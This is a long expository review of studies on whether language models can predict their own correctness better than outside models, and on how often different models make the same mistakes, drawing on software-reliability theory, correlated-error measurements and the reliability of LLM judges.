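A probe on a model's internal states can catch some errors that the model repeats every time. But when Tan and colleagues had larger models read the same answers, the larger models' states predicted the errors better, and the first model's states added almost nothing. That is surprising if a model has special access to its own uncertainty. Such access would depend on privileged information, meaning information about the model's correctness that is in its internal states but that an outside observer cannot recover. Nothing can fully replace self-assessment if models have a lot of this information. But if they have little, an outsider can judge their answers just as well, and should judge better if it doesn't share their blind spots.

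### The test

The usual test needs two models, A and B, and a record of which questions A answered correctly. Researchers build one predictor on A and another on B, train both on that record, and have both predict A's correctness on new questions. If A's states hold privileged information, the predictor built on A should be more accurate.

One such comparison can mislead, because B may simply be a better judge of every model. The remedy is to run the test again with B as the target. If a(B→A) is the AUROC when B predicts A's correctness, the average advantage of self-prediction is

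D = ½ [a(A→A) − a(B→A) + a(B→B) − a(A→B)].

If B has the same advantage in judging both models, that advantage is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this test in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They used two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different training text. Each learned to estimate P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer to a TriviaQA question, before seeing any answer. Both models predicted which questions A could answer equally well (AUROC 0.863), but B was better than A at predicting which questions B could answer (0.872 against 0.846). Averaged over the two models, the advantage of self-prediction, D, is about 0.013. Kadavath and colleagues call the result mixed but encouraging.

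On the 650 questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, A's was 41% and B's was 48%. A shared sense of difficulty can't explain this crossover, because easier questions would raise both averages. But each model had been trained on its own record of successes, so it could have learned its weak subjects from that record without any introspection.

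### Two large models predict each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the test with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice academic questions. Each predictor trained on about 10,000 graded answers and then judged about 3,500 others. Its output was yes or no, and the probability of "yes" was its confidence. In one version its input included only the question, and in the other it also included the target's full response.

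| Predictor | Target | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. They emphasise accuracy. Given only the question, Llama correctly predicted whether its answer would be right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen did so for Llama's answers 78.2% of the time. These figures are weak evidence because Llama gets about 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting a right answer would be just as accurate.

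The AUROCs are better evidence, and they mostly support the conclusion. With the question only, D is about 0.013, the same as in 2022. It is also slightly positive in two pairs of smaller models (0.009 and 0.005). Each AUROC has a sampling error of roughly 0.01, so these advantages could be due to chance, or they could be real but very small.

When the predictors saw the response, self-prediction did worse, with a D of about −0.02. Qwen judged Llama's answers much more accurately than Llama did, and even more accurately than it judged its own. Qwen is the more accurate model on MMLU, at 83.5%, so it often gets the right answer when Llama doesn't. A model that has learned something false will tend to give the false answer and then judge it correct. This is a shared blind spot, and here a more accurate outside model could detect errors that Llama missed.

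The same thing happened within the Gemma3 family. After training, the 4B model judged its own answers correctly 69% of the time, and the 27B model did so 83% of the time.

Training might have masked an existing ability to introspect, so Xiao and colleagues also tested five small models without this training. Qwen3-8B was the best at predicting whether each of the five models' answers were correct, with AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.84. The other four predicted their own correctness with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.72.

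### One judge for many models

If a model has no advantage in judging its own answers, one model can learn from many models' mistakes to predict whether an answer is correct. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, a few of them far larger, and call the result a generalized correctness model. The table compares it with P(True) from the model that gave the answers. The last two models in the table were not among the eight.

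| Target | AUROC, own P(True) | AUROC, general judge | ECE, own P(True) | ECE, general judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.200 | 0.025 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.042 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.074 | 0.029 |

P(True) had no training on graded answers, so much of the gap reflects the effect of training, regardless of which model is trained. A fairer comparison is with Qwen3-8B trained to predict only its own correctness. It had an AUROC of 0.835 on its own answers, against 0.867 for the general judge, but the general judge was trained on about eight times as many examples.

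Most of what the judge learned applies to models in general. When a version of the judge was given only the question and the chosen letter, leaving out the target's name lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. Of the things that transferred between models, the judge's own knowledge of the right answer helped most. The wording of a response and the type of question also helped.

The skill transferred less well to new questions than to new models. On TriviaQA, the judge trained on MMLU ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA (0.896 against 0.895), but its ECE was higher (0.105 against 0.023). Rescaling the scores with 5% of the TriviaQA data lowered the ECE to 0.031. On a new subject with no graded answers, the judge's ranking is more trustworthy than its percentages.

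### A shared sense of difficulty

Xiao and colleagues tested what a model can learn to predict, while *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) examines what models say without such training. Moran and Whiting asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, allowing only a yes or no. The benchmarks covered factual recall, academic knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific code, and each supplied between 421 and 1,000 questions. The models also answered the questions in a separate step.

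The ordinary correlation between two models' yes-or-no replies depends partly on how often each model answers yes. Suppose two models rank questions by difficulty in exactly the same order, but one answers yes to 90% of them and the other to 50%. The correlation between their replies is only 0.33. Tetrachoric correlation corrects for this by assuming that each reply comes from a hidden score that follows a bell curve, and that each model answers yes when the score passes its own threshold. It then estimates the correlation between the hidden scores, which is 1 for these two models.

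Factor analysis then looks for a few common scales that could explain the correlations among all the models. On SQuAD, a set of factual questions that Moran and Whiting used without the source passages, a single scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. The models largely agreed on which questions were hard but differed in how readily they answered yes. One scale also dominated on the academic and legal questions, though less strongly. The bell-curve assumption fails on most of the mathematics and code questions, so the factor results there are only exploratory.

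Performance on SQuAD also follows one main scale, which accounts for about 68% of the variation. If the two scales matched, a shared sense of difficulty would be enough for a model. Questions' positions on the two scales correlated at 0.59, but the correlation fell to 0.23 on contested questions, where between 10% and 90% of the models were right and between 10% and 90% said yes. The same restriction lowered it from 0.38 to 0.19 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.43 to 0.08 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems.

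Removing the extremes lowers almost any correlation, so part of this fall is automatic. Still, the shared scale seems useful mainly for identifying questions that nearly all or nearly no models can answer. It helps little with confidently wrong answers to questions that half the models get right.

### When one model is more confident than another

Even with a shared scale, a model could have private knowledge of its own correctness. Pairwise calibration tests for this by checking whether model A is more likely than model B to be right when A's confidence is "yes" and B's is "no". For each question, the method subtracts B's confidence from A's and B's result from A's, so each difference is −1, 0 or 1. Kendall's tau then measures how closely the two differences are related. It is 0 if there is no relation and 1 if they always match.

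The average over all pairs was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH, a set of competition problems. These values are tiny, but further above zero than chance would explain. Moran and Whiting also calculated the values expected if every model kept its own link between confidence and success but shared nothing with the others. Except on MATH, these were clearly higher than the real values, so nearly all of a model's ability to predict its success comes from the shared sense of difficulty.

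Differences in overall accuracy can explain even the small remaining relation. A strong model that usually answers yes and a weak one that usually answers no will produce a positive tau even if those answers carry no information about particular questions. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on SQuAD and MMLU-Pro.

The effect remained on MATH, but only in pairs that combined a reasoning model with an ordinary one (a median of 0.129). When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and based their reply on the attempt. Moran and Whiting regard this as a workaround rather than self-knowledge. The distinction may not matter to a user, since an attempt is useful evidence. But an attempt is poor protection against a blind spot, because a wrong method that looks convincing to the model will probably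 look just as convincing during the attempt.

Moran and Whiting then took a typical model for each benchmark, with two for SQuAD, and asked each model for its confidence 20 times. The table gives the AUROC of three signals for predicting whether each model would be right. Pooled confidence averages all the models' single replies. The text classifier uses simple features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as length and counts of words like "maybe" and "wait".

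| Questions | Model | Own confidence | Pooled confidence | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| LegalBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

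Pooled confidence predicted a model's correctness better than the model's own confidence in six of the seven rows, and equally well in the other. But the pool includes stronger models and averages out their individual quirks, so it could do better even if a model's own confidence contains information the pool lacks. A better test would check whether adding the model's own confidence to the pooled figure improves the prediction. Still, for predicting whether GPT-4o will solve a mathematics problem, asking many models is more informative than asking GPT-4o 20 times.

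The classifier's results suggest that what models write contains clues about their correctness that their final yes or no doesn't reflect. However, the classifier was trained on graded answers, while the models' replies involved no such training. An outsider can also read these clues, so they aren't privileged information.

### Questions that separate the models

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test can hide private information. They tested three open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Their probes read a model's internal states at the end of the question, before the model wrote any answer. Across all the questions together, probes on a model's own states had no reliable advantage over probes on another model's states in predicting whether that model would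 answer correctly, much as Xiao and colleagues found.

But any two of the models were usually right or wrong together, on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. If a probe could predict perfectly from B's states whether B would be right, using no other information, it would also predict A's correctness on about 80% of the factual questions. B's private information would then be mistaken for public information about A, and the test would show little or no advantage for A's own states.

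Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes only on the disagreement subset, the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They trained the probes on all questions because, within the subset, A is right exactly when B is wrong, so a probe trained only there could predict A's success by inverting B's signal.

On the factual questions, a model's own states now won in all nine combinations of model and question set. On mathematics they had no advantage. The reported size of the factual advantage, about 5%, is easy to misread. It is the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that a model's own states close:

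gap closed = (AUROC from own states − best AUROC from another model) / (1 − best AUROC from another model).

The gain is smaller when measured in AUROC itself. In a version of the test that also allowed Qwen-3-32B as an outsider, the gains for the three models were 0.015 to 0.034 averaged over layers and 0.03 to 0.08 at the best layer. Dividing these gains by the reported shares implies that the probes on a model's own states had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 averaged over layers, and at most about 0.59 at the best layer. So when two models differ on a fact, a model's own states barely indicate whether it is right.

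Testing on the disagreement subset also puts the outsider at a disadvantage. During training, signs that B will succeed are good evidence that A will too. On this subset the same signs are misleading, which may be why several outside probes scored slightly below 0.5. This doesn't explain the result away, since B's states can mislead a probe this way only if they hold something specific to B. But the subset makes the advantage of A's own states look larger than the amount of useful information they add.

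Two details support the view that the private signal comes from memory. The signal was absent in the early layers and began to grow at about layers 10 to 15, where other work has found that models retrieve facts. It also appeared only on factual questions. Whether a model can recall a band's first concert depends on what it memorised, but any model can estimate the difficulty of a mathematics problem mostly from the problem itself. The larger Qwen-3-32B had the same kind of advantage on two of the three factual sets.

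Another way to control for question difficulty is to compare a right and a wrong answer from the same model to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with a small model on logic puzzles. A probe that read the model's states over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A simple word-based classifier that read the same 48 tokens as text did so in 75%. The states therefore contained information about correctness beyond question difficulty, but most of it was also available in the text.

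### Predicting behaviour is a different task

The best-known evidence for privileged access concerns what a model will do, not whether it will be right. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own replies, such as the second character of a word or whether a number would be even, without first writing the reply. They also trained other models on the same examples of the first models' behaviour.

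On new kinds of task, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

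Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's replies, with no new questions about itself in the training data. Its predictions of its own behaviour then matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised facts about itself.

The advantage had limits. Models could not predict features of long replies, such as the main character of a story they would write. Self-prediction also didn't help in predicting whether a model would change its answer when a user questioned it. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) adds that the models needed special training to show strong signs of introspection, so the result may not apply to models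 as people normally use them.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts a feature of its reply by simulating the reply internally and reading off that feature. This would give it an advantage in predicting whether its reply will be an even number or what the second letter will be, because those features depend only on the reply. Whether the reply is correct also depends on the world. A model that simulates its answer to the hydrochloric acid question would arrive at hydrogen gas and accurately predict that it would confidently say so, but the simulation would not reveal that the answer is false.

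Simulation could still help, most of all when a model is unsure of its answer. If its probability is spread over several names, it can predict before answering that it may be wrong. An outsider with a different memory doesn't have access to that spread.

Researchers have also looked for this advantage in models' explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured what share of the possible improvement in these predictions the explanation delivered. For comparison, they replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had made the same decision.

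A model's own explanations produced 30% to 36% of the possible improvement, depending on the family, and other models' explanations produced 28% to 33%. The model's own explanations did better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so any capable model could have supplied most of an explanation's value. Some of the advantage may come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma models, which do not reason first, also had an advantage, though the smallest of the five. For 5% to 15% of the models' own explanations, all five predictors made a wrong prediction.

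The newest test found no advantage. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected examples of odd behaviour on ordinary prompts and tested the causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function with inputs named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 replies, it said the function returns values from 2 to 9 for a given input, when the true range is 2 to 11. After they renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 replies.

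The model relied on the range suggested by the names instead of doing the arithmetic. This illustrates a false association, although the study did not measure the model's confidence. Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Both are small, and GPT-3.5, the weakest model in Binder's study, also had almost no advantage in predicting itself, so a larger model might do better. So far, there is no evidence that a model can identify through introspection which feature of a prompt caused its error.

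### What a private signal is worth on confident errors

The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. An outsider can see most of what predicts a model's correctness, which is how hard the question is and, once there is an answer, whether it is true. A model's states also seem to contain a little private information about its own memory, which a trained probe can detect on factual questions that some models get right and others get wrong. Moran and Whiting's pairwise test also depends on such questions, so agreement between models can't explain why they found no private information on facts. Perhaps they found none because they relied on the model's yes or no before answering, which is a much cruder measure than a probe. If so, the information is in the model's states but doesn't affect what the model says.

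A probe with an AUROC of 0.55 is of little use by itself for catching errors. Suppose models A and B give different answers to 200 questions, A gets 100 of them wrong, and a probe on A's internal states has that AUROC. If the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 50 of A's errors also flags 43 right answers. A person who checked 93 of the 200 answers at random would find 46 or 47 errors on average.

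None of these studies separates confident errors from hesitant ones, and there are reasons to expect the private signal to be weakest on the confident ones. If the signal reflects how well recall went, it should work when recall visibly fails. But in the study by Cheang and colleagues, false associations left internal states that closely resembled correct recall, so the signal would wrongly mark them as correct. The signal may work better on guesses that training has made look certain, because the model never learned the fact and its internal states may still differ from those behind real recall, even when its output doesn't.

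Tan and colleagues' results on self-consistent errors, which a model keeps repeating, come closest to directly comparing a model's knowledge of its own correctness with an outsider's. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own states detected its self-consistent errors only slightly better than probes on two smaller models, and worse than probes on two much larger ones. Any private information the model had about these errors was therefore less useful for detecting them than the larger models' greater knowledge.

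How much an outsider can help depends on how often different models make the same mistakes. The disagreement subset can't test this, because it leaves out every question that both models got wrong. If both models confidently gave the same wrong answer, comparing their answers would give no warning, and neither model's states would be likely to give much.

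## Do different models make the same confident mistakes?

If two models fail independently and each is wrong on 20% of questions, both will be wrong on only 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2). The second model would correctly answer most of the questions the first got wrong, so comparing their answers would expose those errors. Engineers once hoped to catch errors the same way in software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Separate teams would write several versions of a program, and the system would run them all on the same input and use the majority's output. This approach, called N-version programming, depends on the versions failing independently.

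### Why independently built systems fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that such versions will almost never fail independently, even if their programmers never communicate. In terms of language models, let t(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen model gets question x wrong. Two models chosen separately will both get it wrong with probability t(x)². Averaged over all questions, the joint error rate is

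E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t).

The first term is the rate expected if errors were independent. The second is the variance of t, which measures how much difficulty differs between questions and is zero only if every question is equally hard.

Suppose the chance t that a randomly chosen model gets a question wrong is 0.05 for 80% of questions and 0.80 for the other 20%. The average model is then wrong on 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 20% of questions. Two models are both wrong on 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.80² = 13%, over three times the 4% expected if their errors were independent. When one model is wrong, the question is probably hard, so the other is also wrong 65% of the time (13/20).

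Researchers often report this overlap as an error correlation. For two models with the same error rate m, the correlation is the joint error rate minus m², divided by m(1 − m). Here it is 0.56. A correlation of 0 means the models' errors are independent, and 1 means the models always err on the same questions.

Voting helps little in this example. A majority of three models is wrong on 18.5% of questions, compared with 10.4% if their errors were independent. Adding more models makes the vote slightly worse, and a very large panel is wrong on 20% because it gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one of their own examples, where the failure rate was lowest with seven versions. In an example they considered more realistic, five versions failed about a hundred times less often than one, but would have failed over a hundred thousand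 times less often if their failures were independent.

A high t doesn't show why models get a question wrong. The question may need a long calculation, or the models may all have been trained on the same misconception. But a model that guesses at random on a question with four options is wrong 75% of the time, so if t is well above 0.75, something must be leading models away from the answer marked correct.

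Different methods can reduce the overlap. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller (1989), gives each method of development its own difficulty function. For a model built by method A and one built by method B, the joint error rate is

E[t_A · t_B] = E[t_A] · E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B).

The covariance is positive if the two methods find the same questions hard, and it can be negative if they don't. Suppose both methods have the difficulty mix above, but the 20% of questions that are hard for one are all easy for the other. Both models are then wrong on only 1.75% of questions, which is less than if their errors were independent. A second model is therefore most useful if it finds different questions hard, which choosing a different developer doesn't guarantee.

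*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether 27 separately written programs failed independently. Nine students in Virginia and eighteen in California each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

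Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on only about 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, we would expect about 126 such inputs from the programs' individual failure rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. That fault made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times, so programs can share a mistake and still rarely fail on the same input. Students wrote the programs, which were short, and Knight and Leveson warn that other applications may give different results.

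### Three kinds of overlap

Two models can both be wrong on the same question, give the same wrong answer, or give the same wrong answer with high confidence. Studies differ in which of these they measure, which explains much of the variation in their figures. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) similarly distinguishes the correlation between models' errors from the chance that a wrong model gives the wrong answer that other models also favour.

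The model in the original worked example answered 1,000 questions and made 200 errors, 60 of them with high confidence. Suppose a second model has the same totals and the difficulty mix above applies, so both models are wrong on the same 130 questions. Suppose also that they give the same wrong answer on 78 of those, and both are confident on 24 of the 78.

| Overlap | Questions | How a study might report it |
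|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 130 | 13% of all questions, or 65% of the first model's errors |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 78 | 60% of the questions that both got wrong, or 39% of the first model's errors |
| Same wrong answer, both confident | 24 | 40% of the first model's confident errors, or 2.4% of all questions |

The models disagree on 52 of the 130 questions, so comparing their answers shows that at least one model is wrong. On another 54, they agree, but at least one has low confidence. On the remaining 24, they agree and no model has low confidence, so there is no warning from either signal.

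### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. They studied over 350 models, mostly through two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On HELM, Stanford University's leaderboard, they compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

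Some models that appear unrelated make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

In a regression on the HELM data, two models' agreement on errors was about 2 percentage points higher if they came from the same company. Accuracy mattered more. The regression implies 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy and 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation above average. On the Hugging Face data, the same difference in accuracy predicts a rise of only 5 points, while a shared company adds 7 points and a shared architecture adds 8.

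Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. If this judge and the model it grades choose the same wrong option, the judge marks the error as correct. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions, the other model on 70%, and both on 65%. Both are then wrong on 15%. If they choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, the judge wrongly accepts 9% of all the other model's answers and measures its accuracy as 74% instead of 70%. In the experiment, judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, and often overrated those from their own company the most. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

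The comparison with random picking overstates how alike two models are, because almost every model tends to pick certain wrong options. Tieman and Markou (2026) account for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks and asked each question five times. For each pair of models, they took the cases where at least one answered wrongly and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. They estimated chance agreement for the pair from how often the other 36 models' wrong answers matched on each question. They then rescaled the result so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means the two models always make the same errors.

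The average excess was modest, between about 0.09 and 0.17 depending on how similar the two models' writing was. Differences in question difficulty could account for all of it, because the correction assumes that models err independently. In the example with 13% joint error, two models that choose the same wrong option 60% of the time would score 0.24, even if no pair had any special link.

Tieman and Markou measured how similar models' writing was by compressing pairs of replies to open-ended prompts together, since texts with common patterns compress better as a pair. After they controlled for accuracy and similarity in meaning, models with less similar writing patterns shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks, though the average rank correlation was weak (−0.22). Similarity in meaning alone had almost no relationship with shared errors.

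### Do better models share more of their errors?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that also uses the models' probabilities. Their metric, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), starts from the chance that two models give the same answer if each picks an option according to its own probabilities:

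c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o),

where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the two models' probabilities for option o. It then works out how often two independent models with the same average accuracy would agree:

c_exp = p̄₁ · p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · average of 1/(k − 1),

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and k is the number of options. The first part is agreement on the right answer, and the second is agreement on a wrong one if all wrong options are equally attractive. CAPA is the observed excess as a share of the largest possible excess:

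κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

It is 0 for independent models, positive if they agree more than their accuracy implies, and negative if they agree less.

In the 13% example, both models are right on 73% of questions. If each model puts all its probability on one of four options, and they choose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, c_obs is 0.73 + 0.6 × 0.13 = 0.81, c_exp is 0.65 and CAPA is about 0.45. If they choose among the wrong options at random, CAPA is about 0.35. Most of the score therefore comes from the models missing the same questions, so a high CAPA is not by itself evidence of shared misconceptions.

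Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models had higher average CAPA. CAPA was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models.

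Similar models also judged each other more favourably. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%). The correlation between similarity and the judge's score averaged 0.84 across the nine judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, it was between 0.35 and 0.65.

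More recent data on judges fit the trend. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models chose the better of two replies, so two judges that were both wrong always gave the same wrong answer. On RewardBench, a set of such comparisons, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as Google's Gemini models had with each other (0.40). Between a leading model and an open-weight one, the correlation was only 0.07. The six leading models had an average correlation of 0.44, so together they carry about as much information as two independent judges: 6/(1 + 5 × 0.44) ≈ 1.9. The contrast was weaker on a second set of comparisons, about safety, where the leading models were also hardly more accurate than the open-weight ones.

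Part of this trend may come from the difficulty of the questions models still get wrong, rather than from shared misconceptions. As models improve, they stop missing the easy questions first, so their remaining errors are concentrated on the hard ones. If t falls from 0.05 to 0.01 on the easy questions and stays at 0.80 on the hard ones, the chance that a second model is wrong when the first is wrong rises from 65% to 76%. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the same trade-off in debugging, which makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

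Wrong answer keys have a similar effect on agreement. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key and both models in a pair answer all 30 correctly. When both models are actually wrong, they choose the same wrong option half the time. If both models in a weak pair are actually wrong on 400 questions, their measured agreement is 230/430, or 53%. If both models in a strong pair are actually wrong on 50, their measured agreement is 55/80, or 69%. The strong pair appears to share more misconceptions only because wrong keys account for a larger share of its measured errors.

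### Questions that every model misses

The largest figure for shared errors comes from a test of Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. They report that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The 87% figure isn't comparable with the 60% on HELM. Manrique and colleagues don't define it precisely, but it appears to be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. If only one model fails, that share is automatically 100%. If two models fail and pick at random among three wrong options, it averages 67%. The share expected by chance is therefore much higher than one third, though 87% probably still exceeds it.

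Shared errors have a clearer effect on voting. A vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while 15 independent models with the same accuracies would have reached at least 98% by majority vote. Since the average model was right on 75%, shared errors removed more than half of the possible gain. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so Manrique and colleagues go too far when they conclude that voting doesn't help. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, but finding out which model is best requires graded answers.

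For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. All 15 failed on the other five, but those five are poor evidence of a blind spot. In two, the right option was "both" or "none of the above". One referred to a document that the models did not have, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a contested legal doctrine.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found a larger group in MMLU-Pro, where 37 models all failed on 160 of about 12,000 questions. With ten options per question, 37 models guessing at random would all miss a given question only 2% of the time (0.9³⁷). Most of the 160 must therefore mislead models or be flawed. The share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged fairly evenly across these questions, from about 23%, which is what random choice would give, to 100%.

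On seven of the 160 questions, at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same answer, and it differed from the answer key. In six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Bradley considers such cases exceptional and believes that most keys are correct, but when nearly all the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key, the question was usually flawed. Similarly, the physicists who reviewed GPT-5.6-Sol's repeated failures blamed most of them on the question or its key.

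A model can also prefer an answer option regardless of the question. Bradley gave GPT-4o nine reading questions, each with three options, 1,200 times each without the passages they referred to. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer over 99% of the time. When Bradley also removed the question and told the model just to pick an option, it kept its choice on one of those three and switched to another on a second. Models that share such a preference can agree on a wrong answer without sharing a false belief about the subject.

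### Answers without options

Multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers, so models that answer incorrectly are more likely to choose the same one. But a model that doesn't know the answer can also guess correctly, which makes it less common for every model to be wrong on the same question.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested the second effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On 79 questions, when answer options were given, at least one model was right every time. When Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, every model was wrong on 10 of the 79 (13%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 22%). Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

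Luck explains some of this difference. If 50 models all guess among four options, at least one will almost certainly be right. Some of the ten questions may also make little sense without their options, and a panel of five models graded the answers. Chen's test doesn't show how many of the wrong models gave the same answer.

Free-form mathematics and programming gave similar results. All 67 models got the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems wrong (5.2%), and in a smaller test all 18 models failed the same 5 of 63 programming problems. When every model is wrong, neither voting nor any rule for choosing among their answers can give the right one.

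Chen proves that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail together. For example, if three models are each wrong on half the questions, and the errors of any two are independent, all three could be wrong together on anywhere from 0% to 25% of questions. On the mathematics problems, a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 language models would fail on 2.1% of problems, well under half the actual figure.

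Faulty answer keys or grading could produce such an excess, because they make every model fail the same problems. The best of the 67 models was right on 84% of the mathematics problems, which is low for leading models in 2026. An earlier version of Chen's automatic grader, since corrected, shifted models' scores by five points on average.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on questions that asked for rough numerical estimates of unfamiliar quantities instead of a choice between options. On the main data set, the errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. On three other data sets, the correlation between different models was between 0.37 and 0.60. Models from the same family didn't make measurably more similar errors than other models. An audit flagged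 5.5% of the answer keys as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average errors only slightly.

A different model is therefore a better check on a number than another sample from the same model, but neither is independent of the first answer. If all the models are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.59, averaging any number of models leaves at least 59% of a single model's error variance. Averaging repeated samples from one model would leave at least 91%.

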